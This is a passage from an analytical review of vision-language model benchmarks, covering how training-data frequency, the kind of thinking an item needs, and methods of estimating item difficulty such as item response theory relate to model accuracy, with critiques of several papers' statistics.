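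Evidence from images points more clearly to exposure, though it concerns everyday objects. In an early example, *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o guessed what structures in the video game Minecraft represented. Its accuracy rose with the answer's frequency in a large text collection. Across groups of items, the correlation was 0.85 or 0.77, depending on how the items were grouped. Averaging within groups smooths out variation between items, so the correlation is probably weaker for single items. The text collection was also only a guess at GPT-4o's training data.

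Open models allow a more direct test. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and many VLMs use its image-processing half. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* trained CLIP-style models on LAION-400M and sorted 1,000 kinds of object into 25 groups of 40 by their frequency in the captions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so going from 100 mentions to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Some frequent objects still scored low. Showing the rare objects more often during training raised accuracy on them, even with half as many training samples in total, and barely lowered accuracy on the common ones. Because the researchers changed the exposure themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation that rarity lowers accuracy.

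A combination of two common things can also be rare. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) generated pictures containing pairs of concepts and tested CLIP models on them. For each pair, they took the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occur together in the training captions and how often they would by chance. This measure correlated with accuracy at 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14% between the top and bottom 5% of pairs. Counting single words would miss this kind of rarity. It may also partly explain models' trouble with atypical cases, since "hand" and "six" are both common words that seldom describe the same picture.

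General benchmarks can miss such differences in knowledge. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, compared 15 older VLMs on telling apart similar flowers, pets, foods and other objects. Two models that both averaged about 48% on general benchmarks scored 77.3% and 58.1% on this task. The researchers then changed the components and training of a weak model, but it still did not match a strong one. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the strong model's far larger training set. They inferred this by elimination because they did not train a model at that scale.

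Training on atypical cases helps, but perhaps only narrowly. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models on simple computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals, with varying numbers of legs. Both models had scored 0% on the altered animals in the *VLMs Are Biased* benchmark. After training, they scored between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. Their scores on the benchmark's other altered objects rose by smaller amounts and less consistently.

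## Does accuracy depend on the kind of thinking a question needs?

Accuracy often differs by tens of points between kinds of thinking, but it is not always lower on the kinds labelled more complex. Benchmark designers tend to rank mental operations from simple to complex and expect accuracy to fall as complexity rises. *MedRCube* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on medical images. It classed recognising a scan's protocol, such as which of two common MRI settings produced it, as basic perception, and placed diagnosing diseases at the top of its ranking. Yet 29 of the 33 models did worse on protocols than on diagnosis.

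### Four schemes and what they assume

The simplest scheme separates *perception* (taking in what an image shows) from *reasoning* (inferring something from it). Some benchmarks subdivide both. *Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20,653 medical questions into three visual categories, such as detecting small objects, and four reasoning categories, such as predicting how a disease will develop.

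Bloom's taxonomy, from education, ranks what teachers ask of students on six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to VLMs with 7,747 multiple-choice questions. Remember questions involve recognising objects, colours or logos, and Understand questions involve relations between objects or a person's emotions. Apply questions require a formula or a scientific principle, Analyze questions include reading charts, and Evaluate questions include judging whether an image is offensive or well made. One kind of Create question involves choosing the best ending to a poem.

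MedRCube's hierarchy follows the order in which a radiologist is supposed to work. Perception covers the type of scan, the view and the protocol. Semantics covers naming an organ and locating a region of interest, and cognition covers diagnosis and severity grading.

To make an open list of skills, a language model writes down whatever skills a question seems to need, from "trigonometry" to "treble clef recognition", rather than choosing from fixed categories. One question can have a dozen skills.

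Labelling an item in any of these ways means predicting how a solver will reach the answer. In Bloom's taxonomy and MedRCube, the higher levels are also supposed to require the lower ones, so diagnosing a scan should require knowing what kind of scan it is. Abootorabi and colleagues use the ranking to organise their questions and do not assume that models follow it. A skill tag is a weaker prediction that some step of one sensible solution uses the skill.

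A model can reach the right answer in a way the question's author didn't intend, or fail at a step the author took for granted. For example, the models that Mayer and colleagues tested nearly always answered "two" for fused kidneys, so their right answers on ordinary scans are weak evidence that they can count. A model that misreads the height of a bar will fail a chart question labelled "reasoning" even if its arithmetic is correct.

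### Bloom's levels out of order

If each of Bloom's levels needed all the lower ones, and the questions were otherwise alike, accuracy could only fall from Remember to Create. Abootorabi and colleagues tested eight models in English and found no such decline. Three of them scored as follows:

| | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88% | 93% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 86% |
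| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85% | 94% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 90% | 78% | 84% | 86% | 77% |

All eight models did better on Understand than on Remember, and seven of the eight did better on Evaluate than on Remember. But the questions also differ in ways other than the kind of thinking they need. Recognising an obscure logo, for example, can be harder than judging whether a photograph is blurred. Six of the eight models scored lowest on Create, but its questions require choosing among four finished options, which is closer to evaluating than to creating.

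Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that models struggle with factual recall, based largely on a second scoring method. This method ignores what a model writes and picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Gemma 3 27B scored 14% on Remember items this way, compared with 86% when its written answers were scored. Random choice among four options would score 25%, so the method must favour wrong options, and the 14% can't measure what the model can recall.

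The scheme is more useful for describing what a benchmark contains. Abootorabi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash assign 1,080 questions from MMMU, the set of exam questions with images, to Bloom's levels. The model labeled 66.4% of them Analyze and less than 1.1% either Evaluate or Create, so an overall MMMU score mostly reflects accuracy on Analyze questions.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ties a question's level to its difficulty from the start, allowing only easy questions at the Remember level and no easy ones at Analyze or Evaluate.

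### Understanding and reasoning in seven medical benchmarks

*MedXpertQA* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, labels each item as Understanding or Reasoning. General-purpose models without special reasoning training consistently scored lower on the Reasoning items. The paper treats this gap as evidence that the labels are good, so the gap can't also be independent evidence that reasoning is harder for models.

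Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, applied these two labels to six other medical benchmarks. They used a small model to turn each MedXpertQA image and question into a list of numbers, trained a classifier to predict the label from those numbers, and ran the classifier on the other benchmarks. Then they scored ten open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, separately on the questions with each label in all seven benchmarks.

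The paper's tables contradict its claim that models consistently do worse on reasoning than on understanding. In 66 of the 70 comparisons (ten models on seven benchmarks), the score is higher in the table captioned as reasoning. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 78.6% on reasoning and 70.1% on understanding.

The captions may have been swapped, and switching them back would also bring the results into line with MedXpertQA's. But that would not fix the overall scores, each of which must lie between the scores on its two parts. On MedXpertQA, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 30.0% overall but 29.5% and 26.2% on the parts, and the other nine models also score higher overall than on either part. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers whether these models do worse on reasoning than on understanding.

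The classifier is another source of uncertainty. It follows the approach of *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), whose text-only classifier agreed with expert labels on 81.0% of questions. If the two classes are equally large and errors fall evenly on both, that error rate shrinks a real gap by 38% but can't reverse it. Reasoning questions in that study were also longer on average, so a classifier could do fairly well by detecting length. Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their own classifier, which had to carry over from difficult exam questions to rather different benchmarks.

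### More variation within a level than between levels

MedRCube avoids the need for a classifier by deriving each item from information that came with the image, such as the type of scan or the recorded diagnosis. It has 7,626 multiple-choice items on five body regions. The table shows the model with the highest overall score, Lingshu-32B, and two general-purpose models:

| Level | Task | Random guessing | Lingshu-32B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
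|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Type of scan | 24.2% | 90.3% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Perception | View or plane | 23.7% | 53.7% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Perception | Protocol | 24.6% | 37.0% | 37.9% | 33.7% |
| Semantics | Organ | 24.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| Semantics | Region of interest | 23.0% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| Cognition | Disease | 28.6% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 52.8% |
| Cognition | Abnormality | 21.4% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 21.8% |
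| Cognition | Severity | 28.5% | 35.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% |

Bao and colleagues write that accuracy follows the intended gradient. With every task weighted equally, Lingshu-32B does score lowest on cognition, averaging 47%, compared with 60% on perception and 67% on semantics. But the averages for the three levels are within about 20 points of each other, while scores on the three perception tasks differ by as much as 53 points. Knowing only that a task counts as perception therefore helps very little in predicting Lingshu-32B's accuracy on it.

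Bao and colleagues suggest that models do badly on protocols and views because existing datasets contain few questions about them. If so, how often models have seen such questions explains these scores better than the kind of thinking the questions need.

They also tested whether the levels correspond to distinct abilities. If they do, a model that is good at one task should tend to be good at others on the same level. Across the 33 models, correlations between task scores averaged 0.41 within a group made up mainly of recognising organs and types of scan, and 0.25 between that group and one made up mainly of diagnosis and grading. This modestly supports a distinction between recognition and diagnosis. A third group centred on body parts, chiefly the breast, so subject matter also affects which tasks have correlated scores.

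Bao and colleagues also ran a test on 300 images, each with at least one lower-level question and one cognition question. They measured how often a model answered the cognition question correctly when it had failed the lower-level one, which they call the *shortcut probability*. This probability rose with cognition accuracy across models (correlation 0.69), and they conclude that stronger models are partly "better gamblers".

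The correlation would appear even if no model took shortcuts. If failing the lower-level question had no bearing on the diagnosis, the shortcut probability would equal the model's ordinary accuracy on cognition questions, so better models would have higher values. Gemini 3 Pro's reported shortcut probability is 57.9%, the same as its accuracy on diseases in the full benchmark. It would be more informative to compare each model's cognition accuracy after it fails a lower-level question with its accuracy after it answers one correctly. If the two are similar, the lower-level question was probably not a prerequisite for that model. For example, a model might well recognise a tumour without knowing the name of the MRI protocol.

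### Rating the explanation

Grading a model's written explanations is another way to compare operations on the same images. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Doubao and Yuanbao, assistants from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, on 198 multiple-choice radiology questions with images, in Chinese or English. Two radiologists read the explanations and agreed on whether each one correctly identified the scan type, anatomy, lesion and lesion location.

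| | Type of scan | Anatomy | Lesion | Location | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 85.9% |
| Doubao | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.3% | 86.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 76.8% | 89.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Yuanbao | 100% | 100% | 68.2% | 84.8% | 63.6% |

The researchers ran Llama 4 Maverick in September 2026 and the other four models between December 2025 and January 2026. All the ratings cover the same 198 questions, so a different set of images can't explain the drop from anatomy to lesions.

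Oddly, however, all five models did better at locating the lesion than at identifying it. Yuanbao got the location right in 168 explanations and the lesion right in 135, so at least 33 explanations gave the right location without correctly identifying the lesion. In these, it may have named the wrong disease in the right place. The lesion scores are within six points of the final-answer scores, perhaps because identifying the lesion often answers the question.

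The near-perfect scores for scan type and anatomy probably overstate how well models recognize them. A question's wording or answer options can reveal that the image is, for example, a CT of the chest, and a model can repeat this in its explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was right 83.5% of the time when MedRCube asked it directly for the type of scan. A model's explanation also need not describe how it reached its answer.

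### Hundreds of skills instead of a few levels

In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) grouped questions by skill instead of by fixed levels. They had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of some 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, 11 of them with images. After each step, GPT-4o named the skill it had used, in several versions from general to specific. This produced 690,000 skill labels, about 15 per question. Moayeri and colleagues merged labels with nearly the same meaning, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation", and kept the skills that at least 100 questions shared. This left 332 overlapping strata, called *skill slices*.

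Three models checked the labels by picking out the relevant skills from a list that mixed the skills labelled for a question with an equal number of unrelated ones. The models accepted 94.1% of the labelled skills and few of the unrelated ones. Human reviewers accepted 95.7% of a smaller sample. The rate was about the same on questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which matters because models' scores often differ most on those questions.

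The three leading models of mid-2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but their accuracies on individual skills differed far more. Compared with the average of the other two, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate on questions that involved computing molar mass and 19% less accurate on questions that involved applying constitutional law. GPT-4o led by 16.7% on identifying traffic signals.

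These are the most extreme of several hundred slices, and some extreme gaps would arise by chance. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested whether the profiles could predict which model to use for each question. They calculated the three models' accuracies on the question's skills from all the other questions, giving more weight to rarer skills, and used the answer of the model with the best result. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% over using a single model throughout, and by 3.5 to 6.8% on MMLU-Pro, the one benchmark without images. Pure noise could not produce such a gain, so at least some of the differences are real. The gain could be smaller on an entirely new test, because the other questions included many from the same benchmark.

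A low score on a slice may come from a skill other than the one it is named after, since a model can miss a question that needs 15 skills because of any one of them. To isolate skills, Moayeri and colleagues turned single steps into separate questions, such as "What are the notes?" for a question about sheet music. They asked each one five times and counted how often a model's answers contradicted each other. Contradictions were more common for skills with low slice accuracy (correlation −0.675), as expected if the slices reflect the skills they are named after. Still, "molar mass" and "constitutional law" sound more like school subjects than kinds of thinking, and the models may differ mainly in subject knowledge.

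Later models also have similar totals but different strengths. On MedRCube, Lingshu-7B and Gemini 3 Pro score 59.9% and 59.4% overall. Lingshu-7B leads by eight points on diagnosing diseases, while Gemini 3 Pro leads by 16 on abnormalities and by 18 on recognising the view.

### Giving the model what it should have seen

Comparing accuracy across labels always means comparing different sets of questions. Some researchers instead keep the questions the same, make one operation easier, and count how many wrong answers become right.

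In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles widely regarded as tests of pure reasoning. In Mini-ARC, a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers had GPT-4o describe each grid in words without seeing the others, so that no description could give away the rule. Adding these descriptions to the puzzle raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8.05% to 20.13%.

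Giving one model another model's descriptions of the pictures had a larger effect. On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects switch on a light, the older model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22.0% unaided, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o solved 93.0% by itself. Most of the gap between the two models on these "reasoning" puzzles therefore came from how well they described the pictures.

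*ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) applies the idea to current models and harder generated tasks, such as colouring a map so that no neighbours match or routing several robots without collisions. The model receives a picture and must return a complete solution, and a program accepts any solution that satisfies every constraint. Most labelling schemes would class all these tasks as reasoning. On the main set of 390 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 75.6% and Qwen3.7-Plus 39.5%.

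For a separate set of 234 tasks, Pan and colleagues replaced the picture with a structured text record that lists every object, connection and constraint but not the solution:

| | Picture | Structured record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 37.6% | 78.2% | 40.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 93.6% | 21.4 points |

With neither the picture nor the record, Qwen3.7-Plus solved none of the 234 tasks, so the instructions alone did not reveal the answers. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 65 tasks with the picture and 15 with the record, so it could solve most of the tasks it had failed from the picture when the problem was stated explicitly. Comparing "reasoning" items with "perception" items could not show this, because a model could score low on the reasoning items either by misreading the picture or by planning badly.

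It would be too simple to put the whole gain down to eyesight. The record removes the picture, but it also organises the information, for instance by stating outright which regions share a border. A second experiment helps to separate the two. Pan and colleagues drew each of 60 problems in three ways, two of them more pictorial and the third usually a table of relations. Qwen3.7-Plus solved 56.7% and 60.0% of the pictorial versions and 95.0% of the third. The third version is also an image, so Qwen3.7-Plus can read images well enough when the relations are laid out for it. Its main difficulty seems to be working out relations from a spatial layout, which doesn't fit neatly under either "perception" or "reasoning". (The versions also differed in wording and icons, so layout may not account for the entire gap.)

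### Finding the step that failed

Experiments like these show how much a whole set of scores depends on one operation, but researchers have also examined what went wrong in individual answers. Gong and colleagues sorted 100 of GPT-5's errors from each of Med-CMR's seven categories by hand. Failures to recognise something in the image were especially common in the three visual categories and in "multi-source integration", which Med-CMR classes as reasoning. GPT-5 scored 69.0% in that category, higher than the 66.1% it scored on detecting small objects. Its lowest score, 55.2%, was on "long-tail generalization", a reasoning category that Med-CMR defines by how rare the cases are.

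Sorting errors by hand requires a rule for answers with several faults. Wang and colleagues assigned each error to the earliest step that failed, so an answer with faults in both perception and reasoning counted as a perception error. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o made 44 errors, 39 of them in perception. Adding the descriptions cut perception errors to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the total fell by only seven. Evidently, about half of the perception errors that disappeared had been in answers that also had a reasoning error.

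Perception and reasoning can also interfere with each other. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) finds that most errors of Vision-R1, a VLM trained to reason at length, are perception errors. The paper also tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B could judge statements about an image at successive points in its reasoning. The model's accuracy fell towards 0.5, the level of guessing, as the reasoning went on. A model may therefore see something correctly at first and lose track of it later, which an item label cannot record.

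Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, replaced human judgement with a sequence of tests. Their questions ask for a fact about something in a photograph, such as where an insect is native to. They first removed every question that any of their four models could answer with a blank image. For a remaining question about a pale tussock moth, for example, they asked the model separately whether the picture showed that moth and whether it showed each of three other insects. The model counted as recognising the moth only if it got all four answers right, which would happen one time in 16 with random answers. If it recognised the moth but got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the moth's name included.

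The four models were small open ones: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The ranges show how the shares varied between them:

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognises it, but is right only when told the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognises it, but is wrong even when told the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

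The best model correctly answered 20.8% of the questions about plants and animals and 34.9% of the others. Most often, models failed because they lacked the necessary fact, even when they could identify what the image showed. A conventional scheme would give all these questions the same label, such as "knowledge", and would not show that one model may need better visual recognition while another needs more factual knowledge.

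Vo and colleagues describe their categories as practical diagnoses, not proven causes. The middle category is the least certain. A model can tell a pale tussock moth from three randomly chosen insects without being sure of the species, so a model that answers correctly once given the name may not have fully recognised the moth. The tests also stop at the first failure, so a model that doesn't recognise the moth may lack the fact too.

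Vo and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict the outcome from a model's internal activity before it answered, and matched the help to the prediction. When the classifiers predicted a missing fact, for example, GPT-5 supplied relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. In most cases, the largest part of the gain came from supplied facts, which would probably help however the questions were chosen, under almost any method. The classifiers could barely tell facts that a model lacked from facts that it could recall once it had the name, scoring 53.5 on average, compared with 49.8 for random guessing. Giving the same kinds of help to randomly chosen questions would show how much of the improvement came from the classifiers' predictions.

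## How is difficulty estimated, and what can a split by difficulty show?

Researchers mainly estimate an item's difficulty by asking people, counting features of the question's wording, using a formula that combines properties of the image and the required knowledge, or checking how many models answer correctly. These methods measure different things, so an item can be hard by one and easy by another. If researchers label items hard because certain models failed them, those same models' scores on the hard items will be low partly because of how the items were selected.

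### Four ways to label the same question

Researchers can estimate an item's difficulty by asking people to rate it or to answer it. Ratings are easy to collect, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses some experts' ratings of text questions as easy, medium or hard. But a rating is a guess about how other solvers will do, so measuring people's accuracy is more direct. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, had 30 adults answer the same 60 items. It labels an item easy for people if at least 80% of them got it right and hard if fewer than 70% did. With 30 people, an item's measured accuracy can easily be off by eight percentage points, so some items near these cut-offs will have the wrong label.

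A question's difficulty can be estimated from its wording, without collecting any answers. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored questions from existing image benchmarks on five features: comparisons such as "taller", negations, numbers, open-ended question words and formulas. They expressed each feature as a z-score (the number of standard deviations above or below the average question) and averaged the five. They then favoured high-scoring questions when building their benchmark, which raised the mean score from 0.00 to 0.82.

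The score ignores the image, so a short question about a crowded photograph counts as simple. Shi and colleagues don't break down their results by this score either, so there is no evidence that models fail more often on high-scoring questions. Their benchmark also sets a different task, identifying the mistake in a faulty chain of reasoning, which may be easy even if the original question was hard.

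Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, use a formula that covers both the image and the knowledge a question needs. Their benchmark has 500 factual questions about images, and an item's difficulty D is the mean of five terms between 0 and 1. The last two columns give an invented example:

| Term | Meaning | Example | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − R | R is the image's number of pixels, rescaled so that the smallest image in the set has 0 and the largest 1 | R = 0.2 | 0.80 |
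| 1 − P | P is the share of the image that holds the needed information | P = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| F | 1 if the model must identify something specific, such as a cartoon character; 0 for a general kind, such as a panda | F = 1 | 1.00 |
| N | 1 if no text in the image helps to identify it; otherwise 0 | N = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 − K | K is how widely known the required fact is, as rated by GPT-4o | K = 0.6 | 0.40 |

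The mean is 0.83, above the 0.7 cut-off for a hard item. If a caption in the image named the character, N would be 0 and D would fall to 0.63. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights and did not fit them to any model's answers.

The formula does find questions that models get wrong. GPT-4o answered 67.6% of all 500 questions correctly but only 37.2% of the 129 hard ones, which implies about 78% on the rest. It led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 3.6 points on the full set but trailed it by one question on the hard set. GPT-4o's advantage may be confined to easier questions, or the result may reflect the fact that GPT-4o also supplied the popularity ratings. If it tends to rate facts it gets wrong as obscure, the formula will select for GPT-4o's errors more than for Gemini's.

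Question difficulty can be estimated by counting how many models answer correctly, without a theory of what makes a question hard. In *VisualOverload*, Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 37 VLMs 2,720 questions about 150 crowded paintings. They called a question easy if at least 90% of the models got it right (986 questions), hard if at most 20% did (430), and medium otherwise (1,304).

One of their questions, "How many bottles can be seen?", shows how the methods can disagree. Its wording contains no comparison, negation, number or formula, so it would count as simple by the features that Shi and colleagues use. The formula in VisualSimpleQA would give it about 0.4 at most, because the image is very sharp, a bottle is a general kind of object and the answer requires no obscure fact. A patient person could probably count the bottles, but the best of the 37 models answered only 41.7%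 of the benchmark's counting questions correctly.

### Item response theory

The share of models that answer an item correctly depends on which models took the test. An item that 60% of weak models solve is easier than one that 60% of strong models solve. *Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from the design of exams, tries to separate an item's difficulty from the ability of whoever answered it. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

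P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, a positive number that sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 2 has a probability of σ(2), or 88%, of answering it correctly, and a model with ability 0 has a probability of σ(−2), or 12%. For a second item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%. The second item is no harder on average for these two models, but it gives much less evidence about which of them is better.

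Researchers estimate θ, a and b from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A program guesses all the parameters, calculates how probable the table would be under them, and adjusts them until that probability stops rising. The probabilities depend on ability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. A difficulty of 1 therefore has meaning only on the scale the program set for those models and items.

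The *Rasch model* is a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. AIMS's *MathVista MINI*, a page from a Stanford lab, reports a large example using MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. The lab collected 253,207 answers from 263 systems to 1,000 of the questions, which covers about 96% of all possible system-question pairs. It fitted the model to 80% of the answers and used it to predict whether the other 20% were right. The AUROC, the chance that a right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong one, was 0.849 for the held-out answers and 0.853 for the ones used in fitting, so the model had hardly overfitted.

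The held-out answers came from systems and questions that also appeared in the fitting data, so the result doesn't show how well the difficulty estimates would carry over to a new kind of system. When every system has answered every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as the plain share of correct answers. It is more useful than that share when answers are missing or when a new system takes only part of the test.

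Both versions let a weak model's probability of success fall to zero, even though a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. A three-parameter version of IRT adds a minimum probability, such as 25% for a question with four options.

### Splitting difficulty between image and text

A single difficulty value doesn't show whether a question needs its image. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, therefore gave each question to each model in four forms: with image and text, with the image only, with the text only, and with neither, so that the model could only guess from the instructions or answer options. Let i be 1 if the model gets the image and t be 1 if it gets the text, and let each be 0 otherwise. Ability and difficulty then become sums:

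θ = θ(base) + i·θ(image) + t·θ(text) + i·t·θ(cross)

b = b(base) − i·b(image) − t·b(text) − i·t·b(cross)

The cross-modal terms apply only when the model receives both the image and the text. Discrimination also has four parts. This version is M2IRT. The paper's other version, M3IRT, keeps the four abilities as separate dimensions, so an item can depend strongly on one and weakly on another.

Suppose a model has a base ability of 1, image and text abilities of 0.5 each, and a cross-modal ability of 1. An item has a base difficulty of 4, image and text terms of 0.5 each, a cross-modal term of 2, and a discrimination of 1 throughout. With both inputs, the model's ability rises to 3 and the item's difficulty falls to 1, so the model has an 88% probability of success. With only the image or only the text, the ability is 1.5 and the difficulty is 3.5, so the probability is 12%. With neither, it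 is 5%. A question meant to test the combination of image and text should produce this pattern.

b(cross) measures how much a model gains from having image and text together, beyond what each contributes alone. Uebayashi and colleagues call it the item's "cross-modal difficulty", a confusing name because a higher value means the complete question is easier.

Uebayashi and colleagues fitted the method to 24 VLMs on MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. The best model on MMMU had high cross-modal ability, while the next two had high text ability but much lower cross-modal ability. The researchers then mixed each benchmark with an equal number of broken questions, made by swapping images or text between items, and used the fitted values to pick small subsets. On MMMU, 3% of the questions, chosen with M2IRT, ranked the models almost as the original benchmark did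 (rank correlation 0.9). On MathVista, M3IRT needed 30% to reach the same correlation. Neither version predicted individual answers much better than ordinary IRT, so the extra components are mainly useful for choosing and describing items.

A test with people gave mixed results. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. On SEED-Bench, how much people gained from having both correlated modestly with the models' cross-modal values (0.35). The correlation was 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. But even with both inputs, the workers got only 23% of the MathVista questions right, compared with 52% for the models, so the MathVista result is weak evidence about people who can do the mathematics.

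Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, criticise M3IRT for relying entirely on models' answers. If the models read charts badly, they will fail a chart question however much evidence the chart contains, and their weakness will appear in the fitted values as a property of the question. Their method, SRCoD, also uses the image, text and correct answer to estimate where the evidence lies. They compared several methods with human labels for 3,000 questions from three benchmarks. The labels recorded whether a person could answer from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. SRCoD matched the label for 61.3% of questions, M3IRT for 55.8% and random choice for 25%.

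SRCoD also lost less accuracy than M3IRT when Zhang and colleagues fitted both to only four or six models. But its labels differed from people's on nearly four in ten questions, so they are a weak basis for discarding any particular question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results still depend on the models in the pool.

### When the same models set the label and take the test

Suppose ten models each answer every item correctly with a probability of one half, independently of one another. All the items are then equally hard. Call an item hard if at most 3 models get it right and easy if at least 7 do:

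| Stratum | Share of items | Average score of the ten models | Expected score of an eleventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 to 3 right) | 17% | 26% | 50% |
| Medium (4 to 6 right) | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Easy (7 to 10 right) | 17% | 74% | 50% |

Ten models can produce 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers to an item, all equally likely here. The 176 patterns with at most three right answers contain 460 right answers out of 1,760, so the ten models score 26% on the hard items. The difficulty labels are due only to luck, even though the hard items appear much harder for these models than the easy ones. An eleventh model of the same kind that wasn't used for the labelling scores 50% on both groups.

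VisualOverload uses the same models to label questions by difficulty and to score them, but the labels reflect more than luck. If each of the 37 models had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, only about 1 question in 10,000 would have 20% or fewer right answers, whereas 16% of the benchmark's questions do. The low scores on the hard questions are still partly a result of how those questions were defined. Gavrikov and colleagues stress that even the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored just 19.6% on them, but they had chosen the questions so that the 37 models could not average more than 20%. The actual average is 7.4%. Any benchmark with enough varied questions would yield a similar group, so o3's score is poor evidence that VisualOverload is especially difficult.

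Differences between models within the hard stratum are more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3-38B have nearly equal totals, 68.1% and 67.6%, but Gemini scores 19.1% on the hard questions and InternVL3 7.2%. On the medium questions, InternVL3 leads by 78.6% to 74.0%. The choice of models may have contributed to this result, although the definition of difficulty doesn't force it. Only four of the 37 models are proprietary. A question that only those four answer correctly has 11% right answers and counts as hard, while one that only the 33 open models answer correctly has 89% and counts as medium. The hard stratum therefore favours models that succeed on different questions from the open majority.

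The hard stratum also differs from the easy one in answer format. Gavrikov and colleagues calculate that random guessing would score 24.5% on the easy questions and 3.7% on the hard ones. Since guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions and 0% on free-text ones, about 98% of the easy questions are multiple-choice and about 85% of the hard ones are free-text. The free-text questions in the hard stratum are all about counting or reading text.

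Difficulty labels are circular if they come from the models whose scores are being reported, so researchers should estimate difficulty from people or other models. Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for four image benchmarks in *AutoJudger*. They fitted Rasch difficulties to the answers of one set of VLMs and evaluated 17 different ones. Each new model received questions that it had an estimated 20% to 80% chance of answering correctly, based on its results so far. With 125 questions from MMT-Bench, 4% of the benchmark, the method put 92% of model pairs in the same order as the full test.

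If there are too few models to divide into two sets, researchers can label the items separately for each model, using only the other models' answers. In the ten-model example, every model's expected score would then be 50% in every stratum. The drawback is that each model gets slightly different strata.

The problem can also arise with people. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compares models and people on videos of physical events. On the items that fewer than half of the participants got right, people scored 30.7% and V-JEPA2, a video model, scored 50.4%. The paper rightly does not treat this as evidence of better physical reasoning. The participants' own errors determined which items were in this group, and V-JEPA2's score is close to chance.

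### Benchmarks made of items that models failed

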